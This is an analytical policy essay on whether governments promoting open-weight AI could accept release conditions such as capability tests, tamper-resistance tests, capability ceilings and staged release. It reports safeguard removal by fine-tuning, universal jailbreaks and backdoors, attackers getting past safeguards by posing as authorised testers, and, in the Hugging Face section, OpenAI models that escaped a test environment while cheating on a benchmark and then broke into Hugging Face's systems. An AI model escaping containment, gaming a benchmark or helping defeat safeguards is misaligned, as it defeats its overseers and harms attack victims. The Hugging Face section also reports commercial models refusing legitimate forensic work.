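# Release commitments that governments promoting open-weight AI could accept

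## Open-weight release and why governments promote it

An AI language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that does arithmetic with them. The developer produces the weights by training the model, which means running enormous amounts of text through it, comparing each prediction with the words that follow, and adjusting the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. The finished weights determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer's help or knowledge.

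The developer of a closed model keeps that file on its own servers. Outsiders send questions through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software query the model. ChatGPT works this way. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file where anyone can download it, often on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models.

Officials and journalists often call open-weight models "open source", but the terms differ. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reserves "fully open-source" for models whose developers release the code and training data along with the weights. Most models called open come with only the weights. Someone who has only the weights can run and alter a model, but cannot see what its developer trained it on or rebuild it from scratch.

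Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, is cheap because it reuses work that someone else has paid for. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at about $6 million in rented computing time. A hospital can fine-tune such a model to handle its own records for a small fraction of that. By March 2026, according to Luong, developers had published more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

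Fine-tuning can also undo a developer's safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as training it to refuse. Malicious fine-tuning is fine-tuning meant to remove safeguards or make a model better at causing harm. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, and Kapoor and colleagues note that customers can use it to weaken safeguards. But these developers run the process on their own machines and can stop it.

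### What a developer gives up on publication

A company that runs a closed model can watch what users ask, close an abuser's account, and repair or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of these abilities. It cannot see what happens on other people's computers. Kapoor and colleagues think cloud companies that host open-weight models could still do some monitoring, because they know which models they run, but no such monitoring is possible on private hardware. The developer can ask Hugging Face to take the file down, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. Licence terms that forbid harmful uses are hard to enforce, and criminals ignore them. Even limited releases can leak. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights soon reached the public in March 2023.

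Hardly anyone disputes that release is irreversible. In July 2026, 32 companies and industry bodies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, urged American policymakers to support open weights. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Chinese scholars share this concern. Gu Lingyun of Beijing University raised it at a meeting that China's Supreme People's Court convened in May, according to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

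Hardware limits who can use a downloaded model. Some open-weight models run on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), but the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). An engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing models changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power and the United States, which has it, already has stronger models. The hardware requirement offers some reassurance about lone amateurs, but less about groups that can rent machines by the hour.

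Because nobody can recall weights, a government that wants to reduce the risk has to act before publication. It can impose a full restriction, which bars publication of a whole class of models by ban, licence refusal or export control. Or it can set release conditions, obligations that a developer must meet first but that leave publication possible. Four of these matter most:

- In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers measure before release what a model can do in fields such as cyberattack or biological weapons.
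- In a tamper-resistance test, they try to strip out the safeguards by malicious fine-tuning and record what it costs them.
- Under a capability ceiling, developers withhold the weights of any model above an agreed level of dangerous capability and may publish everything below it.
- In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, for example from vetted testers to a paid service to published weights.

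The ceiling has the same effect as a ban for any model that stays above it. It counts as a condition only because most models would fall below it.

### Marginal risk

The value of any of these obligations depends on how much harm a release would add. Kapoor and colleagues call this marginal risk, meaning the increase in risk from deliberate misuse beyond what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. For example, an open-weight model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but if the same information is on the internet, the model's answer alone is weak evidence that releasing it adds risk.

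Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment of marginal risk into six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and who is likely to carry it out, establishes how large the risk is without open models, and examines existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the steps to two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, where defenders can use the same tools. They judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people made without consent, because fine-tuned image models let people with no special skill produce them and defences are weak.

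The method has held up better than the conclusion about software flaws. In early 2024 the authors knew of no case in which attackers had used open models to find vulnerabilities automatically. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic held back a closed model, Mythos Preview, because it could discover and exploit unknown flaws. In July the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber capability by only four to seven months.

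The marginal risk of a new open-weight model also depends on the baseline. The model may add a great deal of risk compared with web search but almost none compared with an open-weight model released a month earlier. A long series of releases can therefore each pass the comparison and still add up to a large increase in risk. An estimate of marginal risk is also not enough to decide whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework does not weigh the risk against the benefits of release or the drawbacks of withholding a model. Governments that promote open weights have the benefits of release in mind.

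### The United States

American policy on open models rests on a passage in the AI Action Plan that the White House issued in July 2025, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan argues that startups can build on open models without depending on a closed provider, and that businesses and government offices can use them with sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company. It adds that academic researchers often need the weights for rigorous experiments. It also gives a strategic reason, that open models could become worldwide standards in parts of business and research, so the leading ones should be American and rest on American values.

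The White House gave federal agencies the modest tasks of helping to create a better market for rented computing power, widening researchers' access to it, publishing a new research strategy and encouraging small businesses to adopt open models. The passage doesn't require developers to publish their models, and it leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". Read strictly, that phrase is hard to reconcile with any compulsory condition, since even a short mandatory test takes part of the decision away from the developer. But elsewhere the plan calls for a stronger science of AI evaluation and suggests that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. Testing in itself is therefore consistent with the policy, though a government veto over publication would fit it badly.

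Officials have since pressed the strategic argument harder. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, linked open models to sovereignty, privacy and customisation at a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers in 2025. In August 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted to make American open source "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Cairncross also argued that conventional regulation would strangle the industry and be out of date within 48 hours. On the same day, the White House told developers it would exclude open-weight models from its new voluntary testing programme.

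The United States wants to lead in open-weight AI but has fallen behind. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, against 15.8% for American ones, and in September 2026 Hedlin still described most of the capable open-weight models as Chinese. The administration wants American open models to win, which is a narrower aim than the spread of all open models. In July 2026 an unnamed senior official left open the possibility of executive action over Chinese open models, according to Semafor.

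### China

President Xi Jinping stated China's position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, urging countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, official English text). He did not pledge to keep publishing the strongest models. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, points out that the line repeats policy from 2023, that Chinese officials also use "openness" for trade and investment, and that a government fully committed to open release might have been expected to say more.

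Xi then said that AI must stay secure, controllable and "always under human control", and ended the speech with a call to keep refining measures against loss of control. Webster takes the two halves of the speech together to mean that the government insists on both development and security but has not yet decided how to balance them for open weights. The government has the power to stop a release. Earlier in July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) described talks between officials and companies about a similar restriction. In October, by contrast, the Commerce Ministry said it encouraged open source and would grant near-automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology on its proposed export-control list, according to the state news agency Xinhua (谢 and 黄, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026).

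One reason for China to allow open-weight release is its shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Cheung and Wang argue that Chinese companies cannot match American hardware, so they publish their models and let developers around the world improve them. Webster adds that a startup with few chips struggles to serve customers and train its next model at the same time, and that open release wins it attention, investors and recruits. Luong leaves open whether China's support for open release reflects a real preference for openness or an adaptation to necessity.

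Another reason to promote open weights is to help domestic chipmakers. By Liang's account, it takes four Huawei chips to do the work of one from Nvidia, the dominant American designer, and much of Nvidia's hold on the market lies in the software that developers have built around its products. When weights are published, Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware and software directly to a leading model.

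Chinese scholars also stress independence. State bodies, banks and the armed forces want to run models offline and fine-tune them on classified data. Using a foreign closed model would send that data abroad. A domestic closed model would keep it in China, but the model's owner could still cut off the service. Cheung and Wang conclude that the Chinese government believes only having the weights removes that danger.

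The last motive is influence in developing countries. According to the Shanghai government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026), one speaker at the July conference promised that China would provide high-performance open-source models to the world. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin has been more explicit about what China would gain, arguing that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them.

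The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the institution meant to deliver this offer. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 (Cao, 2025, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*), and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil (bne IntelliNews, 2026, *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules*). WAICO is based in Shanghai, and the Henan government's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026) describes it as the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier, except that WAICO mainly offers access to models instead of money. Xi's specific pledges in Shanghai were more ordinary and did not commit China to publishing any particular model. He promised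 5,000 training places, regional cooperation centres and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

Governments that do not train leading models also have a stake in open-weight release, because they use the models. Singapore's national AI programme could build a recent model on Qwen because Alibaba had published the weights.

### What each motive requires

Some of these motives only require that weights be released eventually. A university laboratory that studies how models work, or a bank that wants a system no supplier can switch off, loses little if the weights arrive three months late. Offline use by state bodies may not require publication at all, since a developer could give the weights to a ministry under contract. Chipmakers could receive weights the same way, though they need current models to work on.

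Other motives depend on releasing models quickly. Programmers build on what is available, and each derivative makes it harder to switch later, so a government that wants its country's models to become the standard would be reluctant to see them released half a year after a rival's. But the weights need not come out on the day a model launches. Even Moonshot, a Chinese startup competing hard in this race, uploaded the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, eleven days after launching it. It is much less clear whether Moonshot would accept a delay of three months.

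A few motives for promoting open weights seem to depend on the strongest model being open. Webster observes that China appears to share its best models with everyone while American companies keep even their trailing models closed, and that contrast would fade if Chinese developers published only their second-best work. Trust also matters, since a product director at Zhipu said that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's API, so its models had to be open to enter the American market at all.

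Yet the record suggests that influence depends less on releasing the most capable models than the rhetoric implies. Alibaba kept its Qwen 3 Max model closed, and Qwen still became the largest model family on Hugging Face. Meinhardt and colleagues found that users adopted DeepSeek's early 2025 models because they were free, adaptable, cheap to run and good enough, even where better models existed. This evidence suggests that a government promoting open-weight AI needs its companies to release the best open-weight model available, which can be much less capable than the best model they have built. A capability ceiling would then reduce the government's influence only slightly if developers in rival countries kept to the same ceiling, but would reduce it greatly if they did not.

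## The case for releasing weights without conditions

Companies that build on open-weight models, host them or sell the chips that run them have made the fullest public case for leaving release decisions to developers. Their best-known statement is the industry letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on Microsoft's website. It began with 32 signatories and had about 270 by August. Three days after the letter appeared, Nvidia and more than 100 partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build security tools on open models. Nvidia urged regulators in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association of companies that sell software to businesses, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, as Dille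 reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

Money explains some of this. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every new model that needs chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue from models that only they hold. But Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, also signed the letter, though Anthropic did not.

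BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) states the principle that most directly opposes any condition: "Tie responsibility to conduct, not release." On this view, a model is a general tool that most people use for ordinary work, and the law should hold responsible whoever does harm with it. By this reasoning, a compulsory test is wrong for the same reason as a ban, since both burden the publisher before anyone has misused the model. But rules about conduct deter only people the authorities can find, and someone running a downloaded model on private hardware may be anonymous or abroad.

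Few of the principle's supporters apply it without exception. In a July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA (2026) recommended "narrowly tailored safeguards" for frontier models that pose national security risks. The signatories of the industry letter oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions" but not testing, and Nvidia wants "rigorous evaluation" alongside openness. Prohibition also has fewer advocates than the letter might suggest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies wanting to ban open-weight models and supports mandatory tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*. Still, some of the arguments for openness support stronger conclusions than their proponents have drawn.

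### Defenders need models they can run themselves

The alliance's main evidence is a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the model library. The intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing machines, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of AI agents carried out the whole attack.

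To reconstruct what had happened, the security team needed a model to read a log of more than 17,000 events that contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes a Hugging Face post that names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own machines. The team finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and no stolen credentials left the company's systems.

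Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that two of its own closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, had carried out the attack, as Sherman recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026). According to Axios, they had escaped from a test environment while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Other closed models refused to help investigate the attack, and a Chinese open-weight model was used for the investigation.

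The case is strong evidence against banning capable open-weight models. A closed provider could avoid the refusals by giving verified investigators a less restricted model, but they would still have to send their attack data and credentials to another company. The case is weaker evidence for other claims. Nvidia credits GLM-5.2 with helping to "contain the intrusion", but Hugging Face credits the model with the analysis and says a separate AI-assisted alert system first flagged the attack. Hugging Face also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

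A dangerous-capability evaluation would not have hindered the investigators if Zhipu had still published the model on time, but a delay might have. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, about a month before the attack, so a three-month wait would have left Hugging Face with an older model unless it had early access. Nobody has reported whether an older model could have done the same work.

A tamper-resistance requirement raises a harder problem, because refusals that nobody can remove could stop defenders from doing forensic work on their own hardware. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received. This lack of refusals is dangerous, but it is also why the model was useful to Hugging Face. Safeguards would have to allow forensic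 work while blocking attacks, a distinction the commercial providers failed to draw.

People disagree about whether open release helps attackers or defenders more. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini, in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026), that attackers already use agents without guardrails and that open release is the fastest way to equip everyone else. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls the defensive case overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face is a poor guide to the hospital's position because it employs AI engineers and had the hardware to run a large model at short notice.

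### Outsiders can inspect and repair open models

The letter's signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which became more secure because many people could read the code and fix it. They argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Anyone can probe an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and the developer doesn't choose which results to publish.

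The comparison with software is limited because programmers can read source code line by line, but nobody can read weights that way. The Office of Senator Cotton has warned that Chinese open-weight models may contain backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off) and that "auditing produces limited assurances". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Both were arguing against reliance on China, but the technical difficulty applies to weights from any country.

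Repairs by outside developers help with accidental faults in a model much more than with deliberate misuse. When volunteers fix a flaw in a web server, its users install the fix because they want a secure server. But a criminal who wants a model without safeguards has no reason to install a safer version, and the original file remains available.

These arguments are compatible with testing before release. If outside scrutiny is valuable, it is most valuable while the developer can still change or withhold the model. CrowdStrike, a security company in Nvidia's alliance, objects that "AI safety is not solved by evaluating a model in isolation", and Nvidia adds that safety also depends on permissions, logs and the other software around a model. But whoever downloads a model chooses that software. The practical response is to test models with attack tools attached, since attackers will use them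 that way.

### A few closed providers are single points of failure

If hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on three or four closed models, one outage, breach or change of policy can affect them all. According to Forlini, for example, the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. Customers of a closed model have no copy to fall back on when its distribution is blocked.

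The dependence is greater outside the United States and China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey that found 49 cloud regions with AI chips in those two countries and 52 in the rest of the world combined. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that most countries cannot train a leading model and that downloading one is among their few ways to get a system they control.

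Open weights protect users from losing access to a model, but not from a flaw in a popular model, which may carry over to its thousands of derivatives. This protection is a strong argument against a ban but a weak one against a test or a short delay, because people can keep running the models they have already downloaded while the next one is delayed. The argument would matter more if a single government office had to approve every release, since that office would also become a point of failure.

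### Closed models can also lose their safeguards

Gomes argues that restrictions on open weights are misdirected because malicious fine-tuning also works on closed models. In experiments that Qi and colleagues published in 2024, fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples undermined the safeguards of the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service. The attack also worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Attackers do not always need fine-tuning. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for closed models from xAI and Google. These are prompts that defeat safeguards across many kinds of request.

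Open and closed models share the weakness, but only the developer of a closed model can still intervene. The argument therefore supports testing closed models that customers can fine-tune, but it doesn't justify exempting open ones.

Gomes also expects restrictions to push demand into unsupervised channels. The evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 security leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. But in both cases people evaded limits on products that were already available. If a developer never publishes a model's weights, outsiders have to steal them or train an equivalent. Gomes's comparison with American limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s has the same problem. Those limits failed because anyone could copy the code, whereas outsiders can't freely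 copy unpublished weights and very few companies can train a frontier model.

Gomes does not defend unconditional release either. The paper supports safety evaluations and staged deployment as a first filter, and proposes chips that keep verifiable records of large training runs. It would also tie models near the current frontier to verified hardware so that nobody could copy them without authorisation. This would restrict the strongest models more than a test before publication would.

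### Conditions burden small developers, and rivals fill any gap

A startup that publishes weights to attract investors and customers may not be able to pay for a testing team or absorb a few months of lost sales, as a large company can. Brookings warns that if a handful of closed providers dominate, they may capture the regulator and end up with rules that keep new competitors out. Unlike most of the other arguments, this one applies directly to tests and delays.

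The burden of testing depends on who has to comply. If every fine-tuned version needed a test, a hospital adapting a model to its records would face the same process as the company that trained it. If only the original developers of the most capable models had to test, the requirement would affect few small firms, and those would already be spending heavily on training. The signatories, Nvidia and BSA give no estimate of what a test would cost, so the worry is plausible, but the size of the burden is unknown. The harm from delay is clearer, because a model loses commercial value as competitors release newer ones.

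The argument about foreign rivals applies to release conditions as well as bans. The signatories warn that innovation will move overseas if Washington holds back American weights. The House Homeland Security Committee found in November 2026 that the United States already lacks an open-weight alternative that matches Chinese models on price and performance. A condition that binds only American developers would therefore not affect the most popular models. American developers would lose ground mainly if the condition caused long delays, not if it required only a brief test.

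This assumes that the rivals keep publishing weights. According to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), both governments had signalled by July 2026 that they would rein in open-weight models. But China's October promise of near-automatic licences makes new curbs there less likely for now. A government can also act against foreign weights at home. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points out that US law reaches Hugging Face and the big American cloud companies. Closing those routes would stop casual users, though probably not a determined group with its own machines.

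### Waiting for evidence of harm

Some people would release now and restrict later if serious harm appears. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that cybercriminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open models, but that the damage would be obvious and governments would act long before the internet collapsed. The post describes bioterrorism as scarier, though it cites the incompetence of most past bioterrorists as some reassurance. The reasoning has some force for cyberattacks, because defenders can gradually patch the flaws that a given model can find. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because the first clear evidence of harm could be many deaths.

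The US government took a more careful version of this position in July 2024. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* recommended monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time". Its *Recommendations* explained that the evidence on marginal risk was too limited to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and that a ban would have made it harder to gather more evidence.

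The NTIA report does not support release without conditions, although supporters of open release welcomed it. NTIA wanted the government to set criteria for which models to test before release, and to publish the results where possible. It cautioned against defining those models by size alone, since Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. It also wanted audits of closed models, compulsory where the law allowed, because open-weight models tend to gain the same abilities later.

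NTIA called that interval the "policymaking runway". UK AISI's estimate of the capability gap puts the runway for cyberattack at four to seven months. That is very little time to notice a danger, agree on a response and put it into law. The White House has since left open-weight models out of its voluntary testing programme, giving up one source of the evidence that NTIA's approach depended on.

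## The case for barring the release of dangerous weights

NTIA planned to watch for danger and then act, which works only if someone notices the danger before it does serious harm. People who want some weights kept private think this is too much to rely on, because a developer who wrongly withholds a model can publish it later but can't take back a model it should have withheld.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects a simple choice between open and closed models, but accepts that users can get around a published model's safeguards. Only one person has to do this, because they can post the altered model for everyone else. On a closed service, every abuser needs an account and risks losing it.

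The case for a ban doesn't require catastrophe to be likely, because even a small chance of a very costly attack can outweigh the benefits of publication. Suppose that publishing a model, instead of selling access to it, would bring $10 billion in benefits but might also enable an attack that costs $10 trillion and would not otherwise happen. Publication would do more harm than good on average if the chance of that attack were above one in a thousand. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. As models become more capable, the possible damage grows, while weaker open models still provide many of the benefits.

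Without a risk threshold, this argument would bar every release, because nobody can show that a model has no chance of contributing to a disaster. Withholding a model can also do permanent harm, for example if defenders fail to stop an attack that a better model would have helped them stop. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, a ban only delays the danger until that release.

The argument is most persuasive where attackers gain more from a model than defenders do. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei worries that biology is such a field. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Amodei treats this as an open question for testing to answer.

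The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, thinks attackers currently have the advantage in computer security too, because they can search thousands of systems for the same flaw while defenders repair one system at a time. Its example is American water utilities. Each serves a small area, so breaking into one by hand was rarely worth the effort, but attackers could use AI to automate much of the work and target many at once.

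### Who would bar what

SaferAI's director, Henry Papadatos, told reporters that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused no requests in SaferAI's tests and was only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. Opus refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. GLM-5.2's capability is more worrying than its lack of refusals, because anyone running the model could have tried to remove any refusals it had. Papadatos's principle leaves open who decides which capabilities are dangerous and whether the rule should be law or industry practice.

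Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shares the worry but has not asked for a ban. In *The Defender's Window*, published in August 2026, he wrote that OpenAI had been releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that other companies had since published open-weight models a few months behind the frontier. He wrote that the next one, due at the end of the month, seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* found that the post linked to Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Brockman recommended faster defence, saying companies should let AI agents search their systems for flaws, clear their backlog of known vulnerabilities and share fixes. OpenAI sells tools for this work, but companies can follow the advice without them.

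Anthropic researchers later tested GLM-5.3 and reported that it could build complete exploits on its own, an ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview five months earlier (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use these abilities too.

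Amodei says that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." The July statement calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei's main fear is that authoritarian governments will build models more powerful than America's and use them for military dominance or repression, a danger he thinks is the same whether or not the weights are public. His second fear is that models will be misused in cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones in these respects because developers lose control of them. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using open-weight models would achieve nothing, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

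Amodei supports three other measures:

- Governments should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.
- They should crack down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release, with weaker ones exempt.

Amodei adds that the testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese government would have to take part. He rejects a ban on open-weight models "as a category" but doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails. His proposal would bar the model's release if failing meant that the developer could not publish it, but not if the developer only had to disclose the result.

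The most explicit proposal for a ban comes from China. Cheung and Wang describe an article by the scholar Huang Li, who wants the government to keep a negative list of models that developers may not release openly. The list would cover any model whose weights could help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems or work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons.

The second clause is very broad, because most models that write code well can also find some flaws in it. Huang's wording would bar Antares, for example, a family of open-weight models that Cisco released for defensive use and that searches code for vulnerabilities. The clause would probably also cover most of the Chinese models that give China influence abroad. A workable list would need to specify how much help a model can give before its release is barred.

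Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a graduated version at the Supreme People's Court meeting in May. Developers would register basic open-source technology with a regulator, while frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or be opened only within strict limits. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the tiered idea to the public. Neither scholar's proposal is law.

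### What the record of misuse shows

The best-known recent case is an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. The Israeli security firm Dream found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files from the operation, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. The attackers set up a group of AI agents that looked up techniques suited to their targets and corrected their own mistakes. The agents then scanned government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Liu reported for CNN that in four days they mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 accounts and extracted 2,500 personnel records.

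Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that AI-assisted attacks had come from overseas and said the agencies had "handled" them, according to *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026). The ministry described a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents rather than the "fully autonomous" attack reported in some headlines. Dream also thought that building the system had required careful human tuning. Experts suspect Chinese hackers, though neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed this.

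CyberScoop reported that the attackers used open-source models, but the two tools it named, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent frameworks, which are programs that give a model a task, let it run commands and feed the results back to it. They can use a downloaded model or query one through an API. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT points out that nobody has publicly identified the model. The attackers got past its safeguards by describing the work as an authorised security test, which requires no access to the weights. The attack is good evidence that AI agents can help hackers break into government systems, but not that published weights made the attack possible.

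A second case does involve an open-weight model. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who combined Hermes with DeepSeek. The agent chose targets and tried to break into them without further instructions, but its recorded attempts failed. The hacker used conventional methods to take data from three organisations and run commands on 11 systems.

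That hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own API, so DeepSeek could have refused the requests or closed the account. OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had refused requests that broke its rules and disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Stricter monitoring by DeepSeek would have been more useful in this case than a ban on publication. But monitoring only works while hackers depend on the hosted service, and because DeepSeek's weights are public, a hacker whom the company cut off could run the model on rented machines.

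State hackers do not necessarily choose the most capable model. The Center for AI Safety relays a Bloomberg report from August 2026 in which Taiwanese researchers found that Chinese state-sponsored groups using AI could launch more than twice as many attacks as before. The groups mostly used DeepSeek because it was cheap and seldom refused requests, even though other models were better. Some also used Claude Code and ChatGPT. A ban on releasing only the most dangerous new weights would still have left these hackers with DeepSeek.

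The known cases almost certainly understate the misuse of open-weight models, but nobody knows by how much. In 2025, Chinese hackers used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught them only because the activity took place on its own platform. If they had run a downloaded model, no provider would have seen their requests.

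### How a ban would work in law

The most direct method is to require developers to get a licence before publishing weights above some threshold. An agency would refuse licences for models it judged too dangerous. A government can also use export controls, which restrict what people may send or disclose to foreigners.

The United States came close to controlling weights this way in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. As Gomes explains, it created a new export category, 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models. The rule required licences for exporting these weights anywhere in the world but exempted weights that a developer had already published. A company could therefore have needed a licence to send a model to one foreign data centre but not to post an equally capable model online for anyone to download. The Trump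 administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect. In August 2026, Cheung and Wang still found no American legal tool for controlling published weights.

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how export controls work on closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide the models to any foreign person, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), the government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

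A similar order for an open-weight model would work only before publication. It would also be a complete ban, because a developer cannot post a file for anyone to download and still keep it from foreigners. Just Security objects that developers would have to check their users' identities, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Khawam thinks export controls can still help if they apply at the right chokepoints. One example is Amodei's proposal to restrict chips, which would apply before anyone has trained the model.

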